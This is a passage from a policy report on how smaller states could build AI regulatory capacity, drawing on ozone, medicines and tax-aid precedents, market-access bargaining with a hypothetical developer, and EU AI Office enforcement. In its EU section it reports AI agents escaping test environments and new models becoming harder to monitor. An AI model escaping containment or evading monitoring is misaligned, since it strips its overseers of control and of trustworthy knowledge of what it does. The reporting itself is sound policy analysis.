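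The coalition could divide the information by how much damage a leak would do. Every member would get the warning and advice on how to respond, such as taking a certain kind of server offline. Only members with secure systems would see the technical details, which might help an attacker. Kenya could then learn it was in danger without first passing a tax-style security assessment. If it later wanted the details, the coalition could let Kenyan officials read them at a regional office.

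States that report also need protection. Suppose Malaysia discovers that thieves have copied a model from a data centre in Johor. If it tells Washington, the United States may refuse licences for more chips, much as other countries imposed travel bans on South Africa. Fearing this, Malaysia might investigate quietly while the thieves use the model elsewhere. Coalition members could promise to limit any restrictions to the affected site, publish their reasons, and review the restrictions after 30 days. The promise would do little to protect Malaysia unless the state that supplies the chips also made it.

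## Does outside help produce regulators that can enforce?

A country that receives a warning about a dangerous model needs officials who can act on it. Rich governments and international organisations have spent decades trying to help poorer countries build capable agencies for chemicals, medicines, taxes and epidemics. Some of these agencies now enforce rules they could not have enforced without help, while others score well on assessments but have little effect.

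### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Rich countries contribute according to their share of the UN budget, with a cap of 22% for any one country. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* records $5.14 billion pledged since 1991 and $3.90 billion paid out. By June 2026 the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Some projects help factories change their equipment, while others train customs officers and refrigerator technicians or help governments write laws.

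The Fund also pays for national ozone units, small government offices that typically license imports, collect figures from companies and report them each year. Every country gets at least $60,000 a year for this, according to the Protocol's expert advisory panel (TEAP, 2026). That may cover only a few salaries, so a unit depends on customs officers and environmental inspectors for most enforcement. For larger reductions, the Fund agrees a multi-year plan with the country, pays in instalments and finances checks on progress. It normally holds back a tenth of the refrigerator-servicing money until the plan's last year.

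Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-damaging substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Fund contributed to this, but so did cheap substitutes and the threat of trade sanctions. GEF IEO, the evaluation office of the Global Environment Facility, studied similar aid to former communist countries that did not qualify for the Fund. It found that success depended on governments' commitment to passing and enforcing laws, and on companies' willingness to adopt new technology. Outside the EU, weak institutions and illegal trade remained problems.

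Agencies built with foreign money also depend on donors' budgets. In November 2026 the Protocol's members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The total is 28% below the previous three years' budget. TEAP had estimated in May that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

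The Montreal Protocol banned production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, for nearly all uses from 2010. In 2018 a team led by the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka announced that it had found, from air measurements, that emissions in 2014–2016 were 25% above their 2002–2012 average. No government had reported new production. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that a follow-up study traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mostly to Shandong and Hebei provinces.

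China had laws against this production and had received money from the Fund for years. But officials struggled to monitor the many companies involved, according to Dialogue Earth. After the discovery, inspectors seized 30 tonnes of CFC-11 in two raids, and the authorities checked 1,172 companies, Climate Home News reported in *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. The Protocol's members also told its secretariat to consult the Fund about responses to illegal production, which raised the possibility of financial penalties.

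Global CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly, from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, according to Science News. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, concluded that the world had probably avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. They also estimated that eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more unreleased CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, probably from the recent production.

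China's regulators could evidently enforce the ban once outsiders had told them where to look. Their own reports would not have revealed the problem, and scientists could not locate the source of the rest of the increase from air measurements. More recently, *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples from two sites to estimate emissions of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-damaging chemical, at 7,600 tonnes a year, though countries should have ended its use in products such as solvents by 2010. These emissions do not prove illegal production, because factories may still use the chemical as a raw material and some of it may leak. The Protocol's members have been considering three pilot monitoring stations, and in 2026 the Ozone Secretariat reported progress in finding sites.

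A coalition that pays for AI regulators would need an independent check equivalent to the air samples, because otherwise it would know only what the regulators chose to report. For example, a second team could retest a few of the systems a regulator had already approved and compare the results.

### Reviewing medicines together

Before a medicine goes on sale, a regulator has to read thousands of pages about how the company makes it and whether it works. Few small countries have enough pharmacists and chemists for this. Researchers estimated in the mid-2010s that regulators in sub-Saharan Africa typically approved a medicine four to seven years after its maker first applied for approval elsewhere.

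Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to share the work of regulating medicines in 2013, through a scheme called ZAZIBONA. A company applies in each country where it wants to sell a medicine. Assessors from one country write the first review, a second country's assessors check it, and the group discusses it at a meeting. Members also inspect factories together. Other southern African states have since joined, and those with few assessors can use the reviews without writing any.

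A joint review has typically taken about nine to twelve months, but it ends only in a recommendation. Each country must then register the medicine itself, which has taken some countries many more months. Speed is also an incomplete measure, since a regulator could be fast by approving everything. A substantial minority of applications to ZAZIBONA have ended in rejection or withdrawal, which suggests that the reviews are more than a formality.

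The WHO offers small regulators a different kind of help, called prequalification. Since 2001 its experts have reviewed medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, mainly so that UN agencies and other large buyers know which products are safe to buy. Donors and manufacturers' fees pay for the work. A review often takes more than a year, including the time companies need to answer questions. With the manufacturer's consent, the WHO then gives its confidential reports to national regulators, which aim to decide within 90 days of receiving them.

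Manufacturers agree to this because prequalification gives them access to very large orders. An AI developer would have less reason to let a British tester pass a confidential report to Kenya, unless Kenya and its neighbours made that a condition of doing business.

### Health scores and COVID-19

Scores are a convenient way for donors to find out whether a country's institutions have improved. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO introduced Joint External Evaluations in 2016. A government scores itself in areas such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning, then foreign experts visit and agree final scores from 1 to 5 with local officials. More than 100 countries have taken part. The United States committed about $1 billion over five years to help partner countries improve in these areas. Separately, the Global Health Security Index, published by a group of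 researchers in October 2019, ranked the United States first and Britain second out of 195 countries.

Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with lower scores. A study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found that neither set of scores explained much of the difference in infection or death rates between countries. People's trust in their government and in one another explained more. The scores measured whether a country had laboratories and plans, but gave little indication of whether leaders would use them or people would follow advice.

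Poor countries failed to record many deaths, so their results looked better than they were. A 2023 study that adjusted for unrecorded deaths and population age found that countries with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality. Still, a donor who relied on the rankings in 2019 would have been badly misled about which governments would cope.

AI and cybersecurity programmes use similar scores. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines a cybersecurity assessment that experts have carried out more than 120 times in over 85 countries. A country can earn a good score for an awareness campaign even if few people saw or understood it. The paper also cites a comparison of seven AI-readiness indexes, which had an average correlation with one another of only 33% to 47%, so a government could look ready on one index and unprepared on another. Albayaydh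 has carried out such assessments, and both researchers want to keep them but add questions about households.

A drill would be a better test of an AI regulator, because a country could not pass it by writing a strategy. A coalition could send a mock warning about an AI agent to each member's published address for security reports, then time how long it takes someone to find and disconnect the affected server. Services Australia was slow to notice a real warning from OpenAI. The drill would cost little.

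### Agencies that look right and cannot act

In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue that some agencies look effective without being so because donors often reward governments for copying the outward form of successful institutions. A ministry can pass a model law, set up a commission and publish a strategy within the two or three years of a typical aid project. Learning to investigate a powerful company takes much longer and may make enemies, so a minister who wants the next grant does better by producing the law. The three call this copying "isomorphic mimicry", a term from biology, where a harmless snake may gain protection by looking like a venomous one.

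Uganda is one of the best-known examples. Global Integrity, a research group, once gave it almost full marks for its anti-corruption laws but a much lower mark for putting them into practice.

Their second argument is that donors and parliaments may give a new agency far more work than it can handle. Even if its staff are trying to do the job, they then stop following their own procedures in order to keep up. A Kenyan AI commissioner with five employees and a duty to assess every high-risk system in the country would probably end up approving systems without properly assessing them.

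Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting with a problem that local officials want to solve. The officials try a modest solution, see what happens, and adjust it before taking on more. An outside adviser helps with the work but does not decide the organisation's structure in advance. This approach fits the findings on ozone aid to former communist countries, where local commitment mattered as much as money. Donors do not always follow it, perhaps because it gives them less to announce.

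Copying foreign rules can make sense. Kenya could borrow Europe's definition of a serious incident, for example, because Larkspur would find one definition easier to follow than two. The danger is that a donor may count the borrowed text as a success without checking whether anyone has used it.

### Tax inspectors on loan

Tax Inspectors Without Borders is a good example of help tied to real cases. The OECD and the UN Development Programme launched it in 2015 to lend experienced auditors to developing countries. A visiting auditor may, for example, help local officials investigate a mining group that seems to be moving profits abroad by selling ore too cheaply to a foreign subsidiary. The local tax authority keeps control of the case.

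OECD/UNDP's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders Annual Report* (2026) counts 165 programmes in 71 jurisdictions and credits them with these results up to the end of 2025:

| Region | Tax assessed ($ million) | Tax collected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5,450 | 2,200 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 1,000 | 318 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 880 | 122 |
| Eastern Europe | 334 | 79 |
| Total | 7,670 | 2,720 |

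Assessed tax is what the authority says a company owes. The company may appeal, settle for less or never pay, so the tax collected is a safer measure. Collections amount to 35% of assessed tax overall and 14% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

Even the collected total is hard to attribute. It includes the work of partners such as the African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), which also publishes its own count. ATAF (2026) reports that audits the forum supported brought in $685.8 million in 2025 alone. After the previous report, OECD/UNDP (2025), the worldwide total for Tax Inspectors Without Borders rose by $320 million, less than half that amount. The two counts must cover different cases, probably with some overlap, so they should not be added together. Neither count measures how much the local auditors would have collected without help. Governments also have good reason to choose cases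 where a lot of money is at stake.

The OECD and UNDP claim that each dollar invested in the programme has raised $125 in revenue. If that ratio applies to the whole $2.72 billion raised, the programme has cost about $22 million, or some $130,000 for each of its 165 individual programmes. Even if the visiting auditors were responsible for only a tenth of the revenue, each dollar would have raised $12.50, so the programme still looks worthwhile.

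What officials can do after visiting experts leave is a better sign of lasting skill. Egypt received its first visiting auditors in 2017, and in June 2025 it qualified to send its own experts to other countries. Progress elsewhere has been slower. Since December 2023, two Indian experts have been helping Saint Lucia use the bank data it receives from abroad. They have helped officials match the data to several open audits, but at the end of 2025 the tax office was still considering their advice on procedures and disclosure rules. A country that gains access to AI incident reports may likewise need years to learn how to use them.

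The same method could work for AI. A British tester could spend a month at Kenya's central bank, helping officials examine one bank's use of Larkspur's model to approve loans. The officials would learn which records to demand and which answers to distrust, and Kenyan borrowers might benefit immediately. But a tax audit can raise money for the next one, while an AI test raises none unless the regulator charges a fee, so a finance minister would have less reason to keep the team once the donor's support ended.

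### Keeping the people who were trained

Training also makes officials more attractive to other employers, as aviation authorities have found. A tax official who learns to audit multinational companies can earn more by advising them. An AI tester trained at public expense could join Larkspur, a bank or a better-paying institute in another country.

Donors often pay for courses but not salaries, though keeping trained staff can enlarge a team more than training new ones. Suppose an agency trains four testers a year and a quarter of its trained staff leave each year. The team stops growing at 16, because the four who arrive only replace the four who leave. Doubling the number trained would raise that limit to 32, while cutting departures to a tenth of trained staff a year would raise it to 40.

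Some agencies raise salaries with money from the companies they regulate. Zimbabwe's medicines authority, for example, gets most of its funding from fees. This frees an agency from the civil-service budget but may make it reluctant to lose a company that pays those fees. An agency can also require staff to stay for two or three years after an expensive course or repay part of the cost. A regional team could offer better pay and more chances for promotion, though it might take the best people away from the national agencies it was meant to help.

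### What AI regulators can join now

The most useful group so far is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

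Members compare methods and publish advice. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced agreed practices for automated tests. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a later guide for outside organisations that test models, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guide covers how to choose a test, how to compare results from different teams, and how to get a model to perform at its best, since a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. France's institute added that testers with little time, computing power or access should first identify which decision the test will inform, then begin with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

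Kenya is the network's only African member. Its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the first meeting, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Members have since run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise led by Singapore in ten languages, one of them Swahili. Kenya can contribute knowledge of Swahili that Britain lacks. The exercise used open-weight models, so the testers did not need a developer's permission.

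A seat in the network does not give Kenya a budget or a right to see Larkspur's unreleased models. Each member pays for its own institute, and even the American centre has about a sixth of the British institute's budget. International Science Council (2026) reports that foreign grants and multinational companies provide most of Kenya's AI research funding. If the same companies paid for Kenya's testers, the country would find it awkward to publish a bad result.

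In October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, Southeast Asia's main political organisation, agreed to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. It could let Malaysia and its neighbours share testers, but the testers would still have to be hired. ASEAN works by consensus and has no power of its own to make a developer hand over a model.

The UN and China offer a growing number of courses, meetings and assessments. The UN-supported AI Capacity Development Network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, and its founding members include a centre at a Kenyan university (JKUAT, 2026). In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) list a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is for AI, and a UN report on voluntary funding for training. They wrote the paper for the World Internet Conference, a China-based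 organisation, and favour a system centred on the UN.

China promised in 2024 to hold ten AI workshops by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. China and Zambia also lead a group of states at the UN that promotes AI capacity-building. These efforts may help officials who have never used a large model, and some governments will trust Chinese trainers more than American ones. But much of this work concerns access to AI and its use in development. Officials at a workshop on using AI in farming do not learn how to check a developer's safety claims, so a coalition should count the two kinds of training separately.

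Drawing on the ozone fund's example, donors could start modestly by giving 100 countries $60,000 a year each for an AI contact office. This would cost $6 million a year, less than half the American centre's $15 million. The offices could receive warnings, record local incidents and make sure the right minister heard about both, but they could not test a frontier model. Donors could check the offices' work with regular drills.

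### Three ways to get a model tested

Kenya could build its own evaluator, share one with its neighbours, or rely on another state's tests. The programmes for tax, medicines and prequalification give some idea of what each option would involve.

| | National evaluator | Regional evaluator | Reliance on another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | Tax auditors who learn on local cases | ZAZIBONA | WHO prequalification reports |
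| Staff at home | A full team of testers | A few testers and someone to act on reports | A few people who can read and question reports |
| Best suited to | Local banks, hospitals and public services | Shared languages and widely used products | Dangerous abilities of frontier models |
| Main weakness | A few resignations can ruin it | National decisions can still be slow | The other state may lose access or stop sharing |

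A small national team is fragile. If ten states each employ six testers, a state loses a third of its team when two resign. If each state instead keeps one tester at home and sends five to a regional office, the office has 50 testers and loses only 4% of them when two resign. The office can also negotiate with Larkspur once for all ten states. But the states would have to agree on which products to test first, and a tester from one state might hesitate to criticise a company that was building a data centre there.

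Relying on another state's tests requires the fewest people, but it is riskier for AI than for medicines because developers keep updating their models. Each test report should therefore name the version tested and expire after a major update. It should also list the languages and uses tested. Kenya needs the full report, because a pass alone would not show that nobody had tried the model in Swahili. Even then, the other state may have nothing new to share, as happened when Britain's institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

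A country can also combine these methods. Kenya could rely on Britain to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, since those tests require rare expertise and secret material. It could share Swahili tests with Tanzania and Uganda, and train a few of its own officials to check how local banks and hospitals use the model. Kenya would still have to order Larkspur to fix any problems found, which requires a law and some reason for the company to obey it.

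## Can states without a frontier developer make safety tests a condition of market access?

A deployment state can influence a foreign developer mainly through market-access conditions, which are requirements the developer must meet to sell its model there. These conditions give a state little leverage if its market is as small as Kenya's, because a developer such as Larkspur may stop selling there.

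Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to developers that meet common safety requirements, including compulsory tests before release and independent audits. The states would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr made the proposal in an October essay for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), because they consider the companies' voluntary promises inadequate. They hope to see a joint agenda at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, though they admit that agreement will be difficult.

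A report described in ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) calls this approach "demand-side governance". It counts government purchasing, energy and investment as sources of leverage, along with market size.

### Five states and one developer

Suppose Larkspur makes a profit of 40 a year in each of five states, and the safety tests they want would cost it 100 a year. The cost is the same however many states demand the tests, because Larkspur tests and repairs a single model. If one state demands them, Larkspur would have to spend 100 to keep 40, so it leaves that state. If three states demand them together, leaving would lose it 120, so it complies.

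If all five states join, two can later leave without changing Larkspur's decision. Those two still get the safer model, as long as Larkspur sells the same one everywhere. If each state values the tests at 10 a year and each member spends 4 on running the scheme, a member gains 6 and a state that has left gains 10, so every government would like to be one of the two outside. Once only three members remain, another departure would end the tests for every state, including the one that left.

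Larkspur could also pay a state to leave. With three members and two outsiders, it earns 200 and spends 100 on tests. If one member leaves and the other two then drop the condition, Larkspur keeps the whole 200. It could therefore offer the first state almost 100, perhaps as a new data centre, which is far more than the 6 that membership is worth to that state. In a coalition of five, Larkspur would have to win over three governments, so the two members that looked unnecessary make the coalition much harder to break.

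To address this, a coalition can agree that the condition takes effect only when four states have joined, so that it survives one departure. It can also share the full test reports only with members and make compliance cheaper. If the states accepted one common set of tests and this cut Larkspur's cost from 100 to 70, two states would be enough. The shared facilities in LaForge and Orr's plan could therefore help as much as an extra member.

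Now suppose Larkspur can satisfy each state separately for 25 by writing a risk report, appointing a local representative and adding a filter for that country's customers.

| States with the condition | Profit at stake | Left after testing and repairing the model | Left after complying state by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −60 | 15 |
| 2 | 80 | −20 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 20 | 45 |
| 4 | 160 | 60 | 60 |
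| 5 | 200 | 100 | 75 |

Even one state can now get Larkspur to comply, but Larkspur can do so with paperwork and a filter, without changing the model itself. Repairing the model once becomes cheaper only when all five states join, and only if each state's paperwork costs the full 25. If each later report is mostly a copy of the first and costs 5, local compliance in five states costs 45, and Larkspur will always prefer it. A coalition that wants a safer model therefore has to specify what the tests must show about the model and refuse to accept local documents instead.

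### Dependence and retaliation

The example leaves out what a state loses if Larkspur leaves. Suppose a state's banks and hospitals rely on the model so heavily that the state would lose 60 a year without it. The state gains 6 if Larkspur complies, so insisting on the tests is worthwhile only if the state thinks the chance of Larkspur leaving is below about 9%. Larkspur can exploit this by threatening to leave even when complying would be more profitable. If switching to a rival's model would limit the loss to 6, insisting would be worthwhile at any chance below 50%.

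Competition among developers therefore strengthens a state's bargaining position. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) recommends that the EU work with middle powers on a common approach that combines moderate state control with competition law, to spread private power among more companies. A customer with several suppliers depends less on any one of them, and a developer that leaves may lose its customers to a rival.

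Scarcity strengthens the developer's position. A May 2026 article in Leicht's *Threading the Needle* predicts that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective. If Larkspur has more customers than computing power, it can leave a state and sell that state's share to someone else. Leaving might then cost it 10 per state instead of 40. The total for all five states would be 50, which is too little to make it pay 100 to stay.

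A developer's home government may decide whether the developer leaves a market. Uppsala University (2026) points out that the strongest cyber capability available to Europe comes from a private company under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. In June 2026 the United States halted the release of an Anthropic model, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. A Canadian policy adviser told the meeting BetaKit attended that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, and saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

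The home state can also retaliate in other areas of trade. In the example, a tariff that cost each member 8 a year would turn its gain of 6 into a loss of 2. The home state would only need to frighten away three of the five members, because the remaining two would be too few to matter. ECFR's *Capability club* says the United States has already used its lead in technology to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. A state could also seek protection in advance by tying itself to one superpower in return for guaranteed access to its AI, which Chatham House calls alignment, but each state that does this makes the coalition smaller.

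Some middle powers could threaten in return to withhold advanced chips or the equipment to make them. Forethought imagines a bargain in which these countries keep supplying chips or equipment and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier models. That might work for a few states that are important to the chip industry. Kenya isn't one of them, so it would depend on partners being willing to defend its access along with their own.

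### How the EU pools its power

The five states in the example are also unrealistically equal. The EU is a much larger market than South Africa, and one government cannot easily break it up by leaving, because the AI Act binds all 27 members. A member that dislikes the rules cannot drop them and keep its access to the common market. This prevents most free riding over whether the condition applies, but members can still underfund their own authorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement depends partly on those authorities.

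For the models themselves, the members have given the job to one agency. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the AI Office can take three steps, each more intrusive than the last:

- Under Article 91 it can demand technical documents, training-data summaries and other evidence of compliance.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code.
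- Under Article 93 it can order the developer to comply or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

Before using its second or third power, the Office may open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer promises to deal with a risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. The Office also holds less formal talks with developers and calls these talks its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

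The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also applies the 3% limit to ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model, though Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for both.

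The threat of losing the market may matter more to a developer than the fine. Suppose Larkspur sells €10 billion worth of services a year, €2 billion of it in the EU, and repairing its model would cost €500 million. The largest single fine would be €300 million, so Larkspur might prefer to pay it. If the Commission can order the model off the market, Larkspur could lose €2 billion in yearly sales, which gives it a stronger reason to repair the model.

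The Act is still less strict than a licence. A developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks, but it can start selling the model without the AI Office approving the results. The Office may also have too few staff to check those results. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy group, that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The law that postponed some of the Act's other duties also gave the Office more products to supervise.

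### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining the power to do so. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he may have seen the letters. Both dates could also be right if the Office sent the requests on more than one day.

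Besides the requests about training content, the Office sent others about safety, security, tests by outside experts and monitoring after release. Companies with the riskiest models got extra questions. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title may be confusing, because Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system and can be penalized only for a false answer. The rules for models are stricter, and Christoph writes that developers can be fined for not responding.

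Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president in charge of technology, said in Lisbon on 9 November that the developers had answered, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office was still studying the replies, but the previous Friday it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which cases had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

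Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A condition that relies on developers to report failures will miss the ones they have not noticed, even if they are trying to comply.

Uuk wrote in a newsletter of 24 November that the Commission was still gathering information. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow this with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare.

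It is early to call enforcement slow. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but imposed no fines in the first year. He thinks the early cases still led companies to take the law more seriously. However, the Commission had more staff for that job and years of experience with competition cases.

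Virkkunen has also suggested a stricter standard than the Office has yet applied. She said in October that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Taken literally, this standard would reward developers for keeping quiet about dangers. A condition for market access should depend on test results, whatever the company says in public.

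The EU has gone further with a much narrower kind of product. Since 2 December, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to make sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. A regulator can recognise a forbidden app by trying it and find most sellers through two app stores, but a dangerous ability in a general model is harder to find, and the model's developer often sells directly to customers.

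### Do European rules change models elsewhere?

After the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, many companies applied its rules worldwide. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. If companies do the same with EU AI rules, Kenya gets safer models without bargaining with anyone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises opposing views on whether they will.

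Christoph argues that companies can divide AI compliance by market in a way they could not with data protection. To satisfy the GDPR, they rebuilt the systems that collected and stored personal data, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers full documentation and customers elsewhere the minimum. Keeping two tiers of documentation costs little compared with building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may require changes to the model itself, but thinks this will influence developers only if the requirements are specific early enough.

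Iradukunda argues that this is already happening. The safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. A developer that has signed the code would therefore follow it everywhere. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Meta had not signed by May 2026.

Both arguments could be right about different duties:

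| What the EU might require | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Documents for regulators and business customers | Yes, by sending them only to Europeans |
| A filter that blocks dangerous answers | Usually, by checking where the customer is |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by keeping a second version of the model |
| Protecting the weights from thieves | No, because a thief could copy them anywhere |

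Europe's influence is therefore likely to be strongest on security and training, and weakest on the information a foreign regulator could use. A developer might also keep a new model out of Europe for a while, in which case no country's version would change. Kenya could investigate part of this cheaply by having its testers send the same dangerous requests to Larkspur's service from Nairobi and, with a partner's help, from Paris, then compare the answers.

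Divisible compliance may even help a small state. Once Larkspur has written a risk report for the EU, sending a copy to Kenya's government would take almost no extra work. Kenya could require that copy before Larkspur sold to its banks, and Larkspur would have little reason to abandon even a tiny market over the requirement. Kenya would rely on tests that Europeans chose and would have to keep some of the material confidential, but it would know much more than it does now.

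### Should middle powers govern only the use of AI?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht says he thinks the whole effort is a mistake. He accepts that a market-access condition is legally a rule about sales, but argues that it in effect governs how a developer builds its models if the developer needs the market and cannot afford to make a separate product for it. He therefore agrees with Iradukunda about how such rules could work, and expects the United States to resist them for that reason.

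Leicht approves of the EU's code of practice but doubts that the Commission could enforce it once it became a real burden, because a developer could use its economic weight and ask the American government for help. He thinks the GDPR succeeded partly because officials worked out the details before many politicians were paying attention. Voters and presidents now pay attention to AI, and he expects that even a Democratic administration would not invite Europeans to regulate American companies. The EU is more hopeful. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels has renewed its push for global rules since the Democrats won Congress in November.

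Leicht's second objection is that a government has limited influence in Washington, and using it to make models safer for the whole world leaves less for the national interest. He would rather see middle powers defend themselves against criminals who use AI, protect workers' incomes, and prevent the spread of AI from setting off conflicts. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly see the best opportunity in adapting frontier AI to a country's own government and economy.

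None of this requires a developer's consent. But rules on how people use AI would not have prevented the Medicare breach. An ordinary market-access condition might not have prevented it either, unless it covered what a developer does with unreleased models.

Leicht wrote before the AI Office sent its first requests. American companies have since answered them, which shows that the EU can get information from developers. But answering questions costs companies fairly little, and Leicht's prediction is about costly orders. It will remain untested until the Commission demands an expensive change to a model or tries to keep one off the market.

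Leicht still allows that middle powers might shape AI development if they first became stronger, and in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* he wants them to build frontier models together. Reed reports that Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Most deployment states could afford a joint testing programme far more easily.

In autumn 2026, two research institutes thought more joint action was possible, though neither set out a plan for LaForge and Orr's condition. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but argues that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency" and a choice between the two. This aim is more modest than changing how American developers build models, but achieving it would still strengthen a later market-access condition, since a state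 with a choice of suppliers is harder to threaten.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds some promise in the September statement by 20 countries and the EU, but calls it "just a call to action". It argues that Britain, which did not sign, should lead the coordination. In the spring, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) had judged coordination close to impossible under present conditions and advised governments to prepare for the moment after a crisis, when coordination might become feasible.

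The summer's escapes have brought governments some way towards that moment, but a government risks almost nothing by joining a shared statement. A state that joined a market-access condition would risk losing a model its hospitals use, or paying a tariff on its exports. It could begin by demanding things developers have little reason to fight, such as copies of the reports they already write for Brussels, while regulating its own banks and hospitals. Compulsory tests that might delay a release should probably wait until the coalition is large enough that, even if a member or two left, access to its market would be worth more to the developer than avoiding the tests.

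## What international body has been proposed, and how would it deal with weak regulators?

No international body oversees frontier AI developers, but researchers and heads of government have proposed several. One would check each state's own oversight. Others would send international inspectors into data centres, forbid the most dangerous projects, or link national testing institutes in a network. Any such body would have many members that couldn't do their share of the work. In aviation, many regulators lack enough qualified staff despite decades of international audits. A good way to compare the proposals is therefore by what would happen when a member fell short.

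### Certifying states instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify states and leave most companies to national regulators. They borrow from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that checks how well states fight money laundering. The scheme would not cover AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

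Members would first agree on minimum standards. In one version, every state would need a law requiring three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need one for any model that takes more than a set amount of computation to train, such as 10^24 calculations. It would describe its data, methods and hardware in advance, and its own staff or outsiders would assess the risks.
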